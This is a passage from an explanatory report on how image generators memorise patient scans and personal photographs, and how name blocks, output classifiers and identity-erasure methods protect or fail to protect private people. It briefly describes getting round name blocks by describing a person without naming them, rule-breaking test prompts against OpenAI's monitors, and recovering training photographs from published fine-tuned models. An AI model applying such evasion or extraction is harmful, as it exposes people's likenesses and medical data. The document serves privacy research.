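The objection is stronger against applying these results to family or medical photographs. Template memorisation seems to depend on thousands of variants with matching captions, which a beach photograph on a blog doesn't have. School portraits share a backdrop, but the child changes, so by the formula above a model should memorise the backdrop and not any one child's face. This mechanism puts a private person at risk when their picture stays fixed while something around it varies. This happens with shop photographs and with memes, in which thousands of people put different words on the same photograph of someone who never agreed to it. Yarkoni and colleagues searched only for products, so whether generators have memorised people from memes in the same way is untested.

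## Models trained on patient scans and on personal photographs

Some image generators have training sets much smaller than Stable Diffusion's web-sized collection, made up almost entirely of pictures of private individuals. A hospital may train one on scans of a few hundred patients, and a hobbyist may use five photographs of a friend to adapt one to draw that friend. Such models can copy their training pictures far more often than Stable Diffusion does.

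### Synthetic scans as a way to protect patients

Researchers who build diagnostic software need large collections of scans, but privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe restrict what hospitals can share. One proposed solution is to train a generator on the real scans and share only its output. A synthetic chest X-ray would show realistic lungs without belonging to any patient. Some groups have already released synthetic scans or the generators themselves on this basis.

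Synthetic scans protect patients only if they are not copies of real ones. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, tested diffusion models trained on four collections. One, a private collection from University Hospital Mannheim, consisted of 242 small blocks, each surrounding a deposit in a coronary artery, cut from 51 patients' heart CT scans. The others were public collections of knee MRI scans, brain MRI scans and chest X-rays. Clinical photographs are a minute fraction of LAION-5B, but here patients' images were the whole training set. The models took no text prompts, so a safeguard could not work by blocking names in them.

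For each model, the researchers generated as many images as it had trained on. Comparing pixels would miss a slightly rotated copy, so they trained a separate network to compute an embedding $e$ for each image. The network learned to give similar embeddings for an image and a flipped, rotated or brightened version of it, and dissimilar ones for different images. A training image $x$ counted as memorised if its embedding was close enough to that of at least one synthetic image $\hat x_j$:

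$$\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(e(x),\,e(\hat x_j)\big) > \tau$$

Here $\mathrm{corr}$ is the correlation between the two lists of numbers. To set the threshold $\tau$, the researchers found the closest match to each training image among real scans that the generator had not trained on. They chose $\tau$ so that only 5% of the training images had a match above it.

| Training images | Software | Training images memorised | Synthetic images that are copies |
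|---|---|---|---|
| 242 heart CT blocks | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| 242 heart CT blocks | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| 904 knee MRI scans | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% |
| 904 knee MRI scans | MONAI | 48.3% | 87.4% |
| 1,000 brain MRI scans | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% |
| 1,000 brain MRI scans | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | MONAI | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The study's headline figures are that the models memorised 37.2% of patient images and that 68.7% of synthetic images were copies. Apart from rounding, these are unweighted averages of the seven rows, so the 242 heart images count twice as much as the 10,000 X-rays.

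### Why the two percentages differ

The second percentage is higher because a model can copy one scan many times. Suppose a model trains on ten scans and generates ten images. Four are copies of scan A, two of scan B and one of scan C, and three are new. Copies make up 70% of the output, but they come from only three of the ten training scans, so the model has memorised 30% of its training data.

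If the model generated ten more images, about seven would again be copies, but one or two might show scan D or E. The share of copies would stay the same while the number of exposed patients grew. Dar and colleagues found this pattern with the X-rays. When they generated 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images, about 54% were copies each time, but the share of training images that were copied rose from 21% to 33% to 46%. Some of this rise comes from false matches, since the same method flagged 3.8% to 9.5% of X-rays that the model had never trained on. Even so, 37.2% is not an upper limit, and a patient's risk depends partly on how many synthetic images the hospital releases.

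### How good the copies are

Two experts each graded 125 of the images detected as copies. One rejected 15 and the other 13, so each judged roughly nine in ten to be copies. They disagreed about how exact the copies were. One classed 26 as exact apart from changes such as rotation or brightness, while the other classed 61 that way. The remaining copies had small structural differences, such as a missing blood vessel or a different calcified deposit.

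The knee scans had the highest share of false alarms, with each expert rejecting 5 of 25. The threshold may be too lenient for knees, because the researchers set it using 226 unseen scans but then compared each training scan with 904 synthetic ones. The closest of 904 scans will tend to be nearer than the closest of 226, even if none is a copy. A generative adversarial network that could not produce realistic knees still appeared to have memorised 12.3% of the knee scans. The true rate for the knee models is therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows, though still far above the 0.03% of captions that produced copies in the Stable Diffusion audit.

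### What raises and lowers the rate

Larger datasets reduced the risk to each patient, as in the experiments on portraits. When the researchers trained on each X-ray the same number of times regardless of dataset size, the models memorised 54.7% of 5,000 images, 33.2% of 10,000 and 17.7% of 20,000. But the number of memorised images rose from about 2,700 to 3,500, so a larger dataset may still expose more patients. When the researchers instead kept the total training fixed, the model trained on each image less often and memorised only 5.7% of the 20,000.

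Overtraining made memorisation worse in every collection. The usual measure of image quality stopped improving for the X-rays after about 33,000 training steps, but the main X-ray model was trained for 200,000. Stopping earlier might have reduced quality only slightly, although the researchers warn that this measure can be unreliable.

Using a network with 25 million parameters instead of 171 million also cut the share of X-rays memorised from 32.6% to 5.1%. Network size made no clear difference for the heart images, perhaps because even the small network had room for 242 of them.

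Another option is augmentation, which here meant randomly flipping and slightly rotating the images during training. With the MONAI software, it reduced the memorised share from 32.6% to 5.6% for X-rays and from 30.8% to 6.3% for brain scans, but only from 40.5% to 36.0% for the heart images. It also made some synthetic brain scans unrealistic.

Switching to another kind of generator may not reduce memorisation. According to the study's abstract, diffusion models memorise more than autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, but the results are less clear. An autoencoder combined with a transformer memorised a larger share of the heart, knee and brain images than either diffusion model did.

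### Later studies

Later papers mostly accept that these models memorise scans, but don't repeat the measurements. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Dar's team that found memorisation rates of 59% for heart angiography and 33% for knee MRI, so the percentages depend on the set-up. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Akbar and colleagues that diffusion models memorised brain scans and chest X-rays more than StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, particularly with small datasets. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes memorisation as common but reducible.

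The main disagreement is about how to detect copies. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing embeddings can miss subtle anatomical matches, while comparing pixels directly fails when a copy has shifted slightly. They trained a network for brain MRI that imitates a standard structural comparison but still works when the copy has shifted slightly.

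Their criticism of direct comparison is relevant to *CRAFT* (2026), which reports no near-verbatim copies from a fine-tuned medical image model. The paper's main test was a direct structural comparison with a strict threshold. The researchers generated 200 chest X-rays, so the true rate of copying could be as high as 1.5% even if none of the 200 was a copy. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict Dar and colleagues, who counted looser copies from different models.

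### Linking a copied scan to a patient

A copied scan shows a patient's anatomy and any visible disease, but not their name. Identifying the patient requires other information. Staff may have left identifying text on the original image, or the dataset's published demographic details may narrow down the candidates.

The privacy risk is most worrying when someone already has another scan of a known patient. Dar and colleagues cite a study in which software matched chest X-rays of the same person taken at different times, even when the patient's condition had changed. For brain MRI, Scardace and colleagues cite a 2020 study that re-identified patients with 100% accuracy. A clinic or insurer with an old scan could learn from a generated copy that the patient later developed a disease, or that the patient belonged to the group whose scans the hospital used. Someone without another scan to compare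 would usually learn nothing about a named person.

Dar and colleagues' experiments show that the models copy scans, but their preprint describes no attempt to identify a patient. In the abstract of the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in August 2025, they present re-identification as a result of memorisation. The claim that someone could link a copied scan to a patient is an inference from studies of real scans, and it is more plausible for a whole brain than for a small block of coronary artery.

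Unusual features may make a copy easier to recognise. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted rare artificial marks in a few training images. Their models either never reproduced a mark or reproduced it only with the entire image that contained it. If real features behave the same way, an unusual implant in a synthetic scan suggests that the rest of the scan is a copy too.

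A hospital has the original scans, so it can check generated images for copies before releasing them. In *Enabling PSO-Secure Synthetic Data Sharing Using Diversity-Aware Diffusion Models* (2025), Dombrowski and Kainz describe filters based on networks that judge whether two images come from the same patient. Filtering doesn't help if the hospital releases the model itself, since anyone can then generate more images. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one record, offers a formal guarantee, but Dombrowski and Kainz report that it usually degrades the images and has not yet worked at scale for high-resolution images.

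Some medical generators do take text prompts, but these generally come from reports without patients' names, so a filter that blocks names would still have nothing to match. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) reports that the traces left by removing identifying details from the text can make a model more likely to memorise chest X-rays.

### Models fine-tuned on a few photographs

Hobbyists often fine-tune a general image generator on a few pictures of one person, pet or object. The two most common methods are DreamBooth, which adjusts most of the model's parameters, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. A user can then ask for "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a made-up label for the person in the photographs. Such a model is meant to memorise the person's identity, but it can also memorise the photographs themselves. People who share their models on sites such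 as Civitai and Hugging Face may not realise that they could be sharing the photographs too.

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested how many training pictures someone could recover from the published model files. It measured similarity with SSCD, a copy-detection network, at a strict threshold of 0.7 and a looser one of 0.6.

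| Training pictures | Method | Recovered, strict | Recovered, looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per model | DreamBooth | 6% | 22% |
| Paintings, 10 per model | LoRA | 1% | 5% |
| Objects and pets, 4 to 6 per model | DreamBooth | 25% | 45% |
| Objects and pets, 4 to 6 per model | LoRA | 4% | 18% |
| Ten public models, 5 to 138 pictures each | DreamBooth | 13% | 38% |
| Ten public models, 5 to 138 pictures each | LoRA | 2% | 11% |

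Wu and colleagues put the rate at about 20% in most cases. That is a fair average for the looser threshold, but the average for the strict one is 8.5%. DreamBooth models also leak much more than LoRA models. These figures are for an attacker who knows the training captions. In a smaller test with DreamBooth models of paintings, the rate under the looser threshold fell from 35% to 15% when the researchers had to reconstruct the captions.

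None of these experiments is known to have involved a private individual. The six public models that the researchers name include models of a cat, a video-game character and a Pringles tube. A set of five selfies is about the same size as the sets of objects and pets, so similar recovery seems likely, though this is an inference. A 25% recovery rate would mean about one of the five selfies. The evidence for newer generators is also incomplete. The paper reports a test on FLUX, but its table of results contains the same numbers as another table about image quality, apparently by mistake.

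Training on distorted photographs reduced recovery, but it also spoiled the pictures the model generated. A simpler precaution is to keep the model file private, because this kind of recovery requires it. But the person in the photographs may not have that choice if somebody else trained the model.

### IDDM and the portraits people post

People who keep their photographs and model private may still post the portraits it generates. Anyone can use face-recognition software to link those portraits to the real person, even if no training photograph leaks. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a change to the fine-tuning process so that the user still gets personal portraits, but face-recognition software is less likely to match them to the real person.

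The software first divides the user's photographs into two sets and briefly fine-tunes the model on the first. It then makes small changes to the pixels of the second set, chosen to make the model's portraits harder to match, and continues fine-tuning on the altered photographs. It repeats this cycle ten times, because further training could otherwise restore the likeness.

To choose the changes, the software uses four face-recognition networks. Each network $m$ gives a similarity $s_m$ between a face predicted by the model and the real person's average face embedding. The software tries to lower a weighted average:

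$$S=\sum_m w_m s_m,\qquad w_m=\frac{e^{s_m/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a constant, not a threshold, and Dai and colleagues set it to 0.03. A network that gives a similarity of 0.6 then has about 28 times the weight of one that gives 0.5, so the software concentrates on the network most likely to recognise the person. A separate setting controls the balance between keeping the photographs useful for training and hiding the person's identity.

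The researchers tested IDDM on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ, using seven face-recognition systems, each set to wrongly match two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. With the prompt "a photo of sks person", the systems matched an average of 94% of portraits made without IDDM to the right person, and 62% of those made with it. With "a dslr portrait of sks person", IDDM reduced the rate from 69% to 23%. The rates were similar, at 65% and 25%, for GIFT, an existing method that alters each finished portrait, so IDDM's main advantage is that users don't have to process every picture.

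This reduces the risk but doesn't make people anonymous. If each portrait had an independent 23% chance of a match, someone who posted ten would have a 93% chance of at least one match. IDDM also isn't designed to stop anyone recovering the training photographs. Dai and colleagues assume that the model stays private, and the first set of photographs goes into training unaltered, so publishing the model could still expose those photographs.

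## What a name block covers

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can check each request before the model draws anything and each picture before the user sees it. A name block checks the request and refuses or rewrites it if it names certain people. Some companies also check the finished picture for known faces. Both safeguards need information about the person they protect, which a company rarely has for a private individual.

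### Lists, language models, rewriting and face checks

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes four safeguards that OpenAI used against pictures of public figures in DALL-E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT that year.

The simplest safeguard was a list of names. The software refuses any prompt that contains a name on the list, but somebody at the company has to know the name and decide to add it. OpenAI drew up its lists from its experience with DALL-E 2, its own search for risks, and what early users had typed. Those methods are much more likely to find a president or a pop star than a private individual such as a physiotherapist.

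OpenAI also used a language model, ChatGPT, to judge requests and write the prompts sent to DALL-E 3. *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, published by The Decoder, shows that ChatGPT's written instructions prohibited images of politicians and other public figures. OpenAI therefore did not have to list every public figure, but the rule worked only if ChatGPT had learned from its training data that a name belonged to one. ChatGPT may never have encountered a private individual's name, and even if it had, an instruction about public figures would give it no reason to refuse.

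ChatGPT could also rewrite a prompt instead of refusing it. It changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii", and LeBron James to "A professional basketball player". Like refusal, rewriting depends on recognising the name, and removing the name isn't always enough. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew real celebrities in response to prompts that named nobody, such as "a famous pop-star". People can also get round a block deliberately by describing a public figure without using the name.

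Prompt rewriting may protect some private individuals by accident. ChatGPT expanded vague requests into detailed descriptions, so when a user typed only a product's name, the generator received a different prompt. Because models often reproduce a memorised photograph only for certain wordings, the extra detail might prevent some copies. OpenAI didn't report testing this.

The last safeguard was a classifier that looked for public figures in the finished picture and blocked any it found. It can work when the prompt contains no name, but the company needs to know what the person looks like. It must have either stored face embeddings to compare with the picture or labelled photographs to train the classifier on. OpenAI's card doesn't explain which method it used. (A filter that compares outputs with the training images is different, because it doesn't need to know who anyone is.)

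OpenAI first tested the combination on 500 prompts, written by GPT-4, that asked for public figures. An early version of DALL-E 3 showed one in 2.5% of the pictures, and the launch version showed none. OpenAI then tested it on 500 prompts from an early trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one.

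These results can't be extended to private individuals. In the first test, GPT-4 and human reviewers could only identify faces they recognised. If the model had output an exact copy of an unknown woman's portrait, they would have counted it as a picture without a public figure, and therefore as a success.

### OpenAI's rules since 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced 4o image generation, an autoregressive model built into ChatGPT, and stopped trying to block all public figures. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could now ask for pictures of adult public figures, subject to company rules such as those on violence, hateful imagery and erotic content. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who are children. It gave education, history, satire and political speech as reasons for the change.

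Adult public figures who don't want the model to draw them can opt out. OpenAI therefore no longer has to guess which names to list, but people have to know about the option and ask for it. It is unclear whether private individuals can use it. OpenAI offers it to public figures in both the addendum and *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025). But Joanne Jang of OpenAI, quoted by BGR, described the list as open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models". By that description, a private individual would qualify if the model could draw them, but they would first have to find out that it could.

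The newer generators rely on language models and image monitors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that check the request, followed by a model trained to reason about the company's policies, which checks both the input and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a similar system in which a language model checks the request. Neither card mentions a list of names or a comparison with known faces, though OpenAI presumably needs one of them to honour the opt-outs.

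OpenAI used Images 2.0 in its standard mode to generate 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and 685 pictures broke them. The check on the prompt would have caught 77.2% of these, the check on the picture 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%, leaving 27 pictures. In a slower mode, in which the system reasons before it draws, the two checks together caught 87.5%, but the model produced far fewer forbidden pictures for them to catch.

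Checking the picture as well as the prompt clearly helps, but only when the picture breaks a rule. A picture of a smiling man in a plain T-shirt breaks no rule that the monitor could detect, even if he is a real person whom nobody asked for. One category in OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 includes religious figures, attempts to get round the safeguards, and compromising depictions of real people. With one of the two models released, 1.64% of the prompts in this category led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI reports no separate rate for real people, let alone private individuals.

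### Private people and uploaded photographs

OpenAI's rules for users protect more people than its blocks do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, forbid using "someone's likeness" without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This covers private individuals as well as film stars, but it doesn't give the software a way to recognise anyone. The rule also doesn't fit a user who asks for a picture of a T-shirt and gets one showing a real shop model, since that user doesn't know the likeness is of a real person.

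OpenAI's 2025 guidance is stricter about uploaded photographs, forbidding users to edit those of any real person without that person's explicit consent. For video, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* lets users upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that they have consent. That safeguard relies on the uploader's word, and the person in the photograph may never hear about the upload.

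When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it blocked users from editing uploaded realistic pictures of children. A classifier labelled each upload as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97% of the realistic children. One in five of the pictures it labelled as a realistic child was something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

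This kind of block suits private individuals much better than a list does, because the company doesn't need to know who the child is. But it applied only to uploads, and the same rules allowed users to generate realistic pictures of children from text if they broke no other rule. If a model had memorised a child's photograph and reproduced it from a text prompt, the upload check would not have applied.

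A fake picture of a real person may not come from memorisation. If a user uploaded a photograph, the model could copy the face from it without having memorised it. This is probably how most convincing fakes of private individuals are made. The slower mode of Images 2.0 can also search the web, so a likeness from such a system might come from a page it has just found. A test for memorisation should use a text prompt with no upload and no web search.

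OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". It is unclear whether this applies to people who repeatedly enter their own name to see what the model generates.

### What a model draws for an obscure name

If a model can't draw a person from their name, blocking the name does little to prevent new likenesses of them. NAMESAKES, a 2026 test by Alper and colleagues that compared 1,269 names from Wikipedia with misspelt versions, provides the best evidence on how far this is true of people who are not famous.

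Alper and colleagues chose the subjects from about 190,000 people with an entry in the English Wikipedia, sampling evenly across levels of fame so that both celebrities and obscure people were well represented. To make each misspelt name, their software replaced every part of the real name with the most similarly spelt name that began with the same letter, so Katie Holmes became Kathie Holes. They then prompted two versions of SDXL and two of Flux for "a picture of the person" with each name, using four seeds.

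They wanted a test that works without a photograph of the person, and found one in how much the generated faces vary. If a model knows someone, the four pictures should show the same face. If it is inventing, they should show different people. The researchers measured the spread as

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is the face embedding of picture $i$, scaled to length 1, $\bar e$ is the average of the embeddings, and $k$ is 4. If $c$ is the average similarity between two of the four faces, this works out as $\delta = 0.75\,(1-c)$. Four identical faces give 0 and four unrelated ones give 0.75. The misspelt names averaged 0.58 on the basic version of SDXL, which means a similarity of about 0.23. Even invented faces have something in common, because a name suggests a sex, an age and an ethnic background.

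A second score compares the average face for one name with the average faces for all the other names. A known person's face should be distinctive, while an invented face tends to resemble the one the model generates for some other unfamiliar name.

The table shows how well the two scores together separated real names from misspelt ones. Each figure is the chance that the test ranks a random real name above a random misspelt one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

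| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Alper and colleagues conclude that the models rarely contain information about obscure people, and that the test is correct not to separate their names from invented ones. Results for the least famous tenth fit this conclusion because they were close to chance, but results for the whole lower half were well above chance. The models may therefore contain information about some people who are only slightly famous.

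Part of the gap could also come from the misspellings. When the researchers shuffled ordinary first names and surnames to make 100 new names, the faces varied a little less than for the misspelt names (0.55 against 0.58). An ordinary-looking name may therefore produce more consistent faces even if the model hasn't memorised the person. Misspelling a name can also change the ethnic background it suggests.

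A person's fame only loosely predicts whether a model can produce their likeness, and the models differ. Both versions of SDXL generated a recognisable Casey Wilson, an American actress, while both versions of Flux produced an invented person. The measure of resemblance agreed with human judges much better for white subjects (a correlation of 0.74) than for Black (0.44) or Asian ones (0.36). About three-quarters of the subjects are white, and views of English Wikipedia pages will understate the fame of someone who is well known only in another language.

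A model probably invents a face for most private names, so leaving those names off a block list would allow few new likenesses of real people. But every subject in the test has a Wikipedia page, and Alper and colleagues leave open the possibility that models can also produce likenesses of people without one.

Private individuals can try the test on their own names, since it needs only four pictures, but a positive result is weak evidence. On SDXL-Base, the published precision and recall imply that the test wrongly classed about 15% of the misspelt names as real. If the model has learned one private name in 100 and the test detects every one, then at that rate it would correctly flag 100 of 10,000 private names and wrongly flag about 1,485. Only about 6% of the flagged names would be ones the model had learned. Someone whose name is flagged would need to compare the pictures with real photographs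 before drawing any conclusion.

### Four requests

The table applies this to four requests. The physiotherapist's portrait appears on hundreds of web pages, and we assume here that the model has memorised it.

| Request | Does a name block act? | Could a real person appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Yes, if the company blocks public figures. OpenAI did in 2023, but now generally allows adults who haven't opted out. | Yes. Without a block, the model draws a new likeness. |
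| The physiotherapist's name | No, unless the company has listed her. | Yes. The model may output a near-copy of her portrait. |
| A private name the model doesn't know | No, unless the company has listed it. | Probably not. The model invents a face, which might resemble someone by chance. |
| "Unisex T-Shirt" | No, because the prompt contains no name. | Yes. The man or woman in a shop's template photograph may appear. |

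A block helps the physiotherapist most. If the company listed her name, the software would refuse the prompt most likely to reproduce her portrait. But some of the 300 pages may caption the portrait with her job title or her clinic, and prompts using those words might reproduce it too. The company has no reason to list her unless she learns of the problem and asks.

The variation test could help her find out. A memorised portrait should give nearly the same face from every seed, so her name would stand out as a celebrity's does. The clothes and background would then show whether the model is copying one photograph or has learned her face. Alper and colleagues didn't test this on memorised photographs.

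If the service refuses her name, she learns only that the name is blocked. The model may still have memorised her portrait, and the block removes the easiest way to check. The block also protects her only on that service. If the developer has released the model openly, anyone can run a copy without the block.

Blocking the name that the model doesn't know would only prevent a picture of an imaginary person. In the T-shirt case, the only safeguard described above that could help is a check of the finished picture, which would need the shop model's face. Yarkoni and colleagues could name only one of the people they found, so a company would struggle to collect those faces.

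### Listing everyone

A company could try to close these gaps by also listing every private individual. The first difficulty is that people share names. Alper and colleagues give the example of Michael Jordan, the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. A list of names can't distinguish between them. If the list included everyone, the software would refuse almost any full name, including those of characters in a user's own story.

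A language model could take the context into account, but stricter judgement also blocks more permitted requests. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation on prompts from outside testers, letting the chat model refuse requests raised the share of outcomes that broke no rule from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. Those figures cover all of OpenAI's rules, not just names, but a model told to protect every private name would probably refuse many harmless requests too.

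Checking every output against everyone's face would be worse. The face-recognition systems in the IDDM experiments wrongly matched two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If a company compared each generated face with 1,000 celebrities at that setting, an invented face would have about a 10% chance of matching at least one. With a million people on the list, it would match about 100 on average, and the service would block nearly every face it generated. A stricter setting would reduce false matches but miss more real ones.

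The company would also have to store the list, which is sensitive even if it contains only names. A face check would require a face embedding for people who have never used the service. OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Someone who stole such a database could use it to identify strangers, which is a greater danger to most private individuals than an image generator that hasn't memorised their faces.

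A shorter list is more practical. The company has the captions from its training data, so it could run the variation test on the names in them and list only those that produce a consistent face. The test takes a few seconds to a few minutes per name on one graphics card. It should find people like the physiotherapist without needing a photograph of them, and a false alarm would only block the name of someone the model hasn't memorised. The list would still need protection, because it would show which private individuals the model can depict. Alper and colleagues warn that someone could use their test to find such people and make deepfakes of them.

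Neither list would affect prompts that contain no name.

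## What identity erasure covers

Identity erasure changes the model itself, so unlike a name block, it still applies when a developer releases the model for others to run. Most erasure methods start from a name, and researchers have tested them almost entirely on celebrities. A few newer ones start from a photograph of the person's face, which a private individual can provide.

Newer methods have replaced ESD, UCE and MACE, three name-based methods from 2023 and 2024, but still use many of their ideas. Recent papers mostly treat the three as baselines to improve on or compare with.

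### ESD: training away from a name

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, dates from 2023. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. At each training step the software gives the frozen copy a noisy picture and gets two estimates of the noise, one with the person's name as the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It combines them into a target for the other copy:

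$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\text{frozen}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

$c$ is the name and $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the strength. The term in brackets is the difference the name makes to the estimate. ESD subtracts a multiple of this difference, whereas ordinary guidance adds one. If an entry of the estimate is 0.8 with the name and 0.5 without it, and $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.2. The software then adjusts the second copy to move its estimate for the name towards the target. Afterwards, prompting with the name steers generation away from the person's face.

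Some related methods replace the empty prompt with an anchor, such as "a man" for Barack Obama, and add a second loss term to keep the estimates for other prompts unchanged. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods typically need thousands of training steps.

ESD doesn't need a photograph of the person, because it gets all its information from the frozen model's response to the name. This is a weakness if the model has never learned the name, because the difference in brackets then contains only what such a name suggests, perhaps a sex, an age and an ethnic background. Subtracting it would remove nothing about the person and might distort pictures of people with similar names.

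### UCE: editing the layers that read text

UCE, or Unified Concept Editing (2024), calculates the new weights directly. The cross-attention layers multiply the text encoder's vectors by matrices of weights before the rest of the network uses them. UCE replaces each such matrix $W$ with the matrix $W'$ that minimises

$$\sum_{e}\lVert W'c_e - Wc_a\rVert^2 + \sum_{p}\lVert W'c_p - Wc_p\rVert^2$$

The vectors $c_e$ belong to the names to erase, $c_a$ to their anchors, and $c_p$ to prompts that the developer wants to preserve. The first sum is small if each name now produces its anchor's output, and the second is small if the preserved prompts produce the same output as before. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step, provided that the inverse exists:

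$$W' = \Big(\sum_e Wc_ac_e^{\top} + \sum_p Wc_pc_p^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_e c_ec_e^{\top} + \sum_p c_pc_p^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

An example with two-dimensional vectors shows what this does for somebody who appears in a shop's T-shirt photograph. Let the person's name be $n = (1, 0)$, the anchor "a woman" be $a = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the phrase "Unisex T-Shirt" be $p = (0, 1)$. Let the original matrix be

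$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, the name's output is $Wn = (2, 1)$, the anchor's is $Wa = (1, 2)$ and the phrase's is $Wp = (0, 3)$. The developer redirects the name to the anchor and preserves the phrase. Since $nn^{\top} + pp^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, there is nothing to invert, and

$$W' = Wan^{\top} + Wpp^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

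The name's output is now $(1, 2)$, the same as the anchor's, so the erasure has worked, but the phrase's output is still $(0, 3)$. If the phrase "Unisex T-Shirt" reproduced this woman's photograph before the edit, it will still do so afterwards from the same seeds.

### When the vectors overlap

In the example, the name and the phrase are at right angles, but in a real text encoder they generally are not. Suppose the phrase is instead $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine similarity with the name is 0.6, and the developer still lists only $(0, 1)$ for preservation. The phrase's output then moves from $(1.2, 3)$ to $(0.6, 3.6)$, a change exactly 0.6 times the change in the name's output.

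The developer could list $q$ for preservation instead of $p$. The formula then gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.75\\ 2 & 2.25\end{pmatrix}$$

and the output for $q$ stays at $(1.2, 3)$. But the output for $p$, which is no longer on the list, moves from $(0, 3)$ to $(0.75, 2.25)$. In two dimensions the developer can fix the outputs of only two independent vectors. The text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1 have 768 dimensions, which leaves far more room, but users can type far more than 768 different phrases.

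*Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam, Adjeroh et al., 2026) measured the overlap between celebrities' names in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The cosine similarity was 0.39 for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, 0.46 for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi, and 0.51 for Scarlett Johansson and Natalie Portman. These figures come from a middle layer rather than the final vectors that UCE edits, and they compare names only with each other, so the overlap between a name and a product phrase could be quite different.

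Erasing a person's name might slightly change the image a diffusion model generates from a product phrase, but I wouldn't call that protection, and a company shouldn't either.

Pham and colleagues report that a model usually still draws a concept after they add noise to the prompt's vectors. A small accidental shift in those vectors therefore probably won't stop a memorised photograph from appearing.

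### MACE and erasing many people

Each erased name adds another set of changes to the same weights, and the side effects accumulate. MACE (2024) is a method for erasing many people from one model. It combines LoRA fine-tuning with masks that focus the training on the part of a picture where the person appears, rather than on the background.

A company that received thousands of erasure requests would need something of this kind, but MACE still needs each person's name.

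### Scoring erasure with celebrities

*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including these three. A language model wrote about 10,000 varied prompts for each of ten celebrities. The researchers generated pictures from these prompts before and after erasure, and used GIPHY's celebrity detector to count how many showed the target. The detector has a reported accuracy of 98%, and its training data included all ten celebrities.

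They also checked whether erasing a celebrity damaged the model's ability to draw related things. For each celebrity, they chose the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated as most closely related and counted how often the model still drew what those words described.

| Model | Pictures showing the erased celebrity | Related words drawn successfully | Time to erase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 48.2% | – |
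| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 106 minutes |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.1% | 6 seconds |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 137 minutes |

By this measure, UCE almost completely erases a celebrity in seconds. The result also holds for prompts in Spanish, French, German, Italian or Portuguese.

The same measure would be useless for a private individual, because the detector recognises only the celebrities it was trained on. Even if an attempt to erase the physiotherapist failed completely, the detector would still identify her in 0% of the pictures, which is the best possible score.

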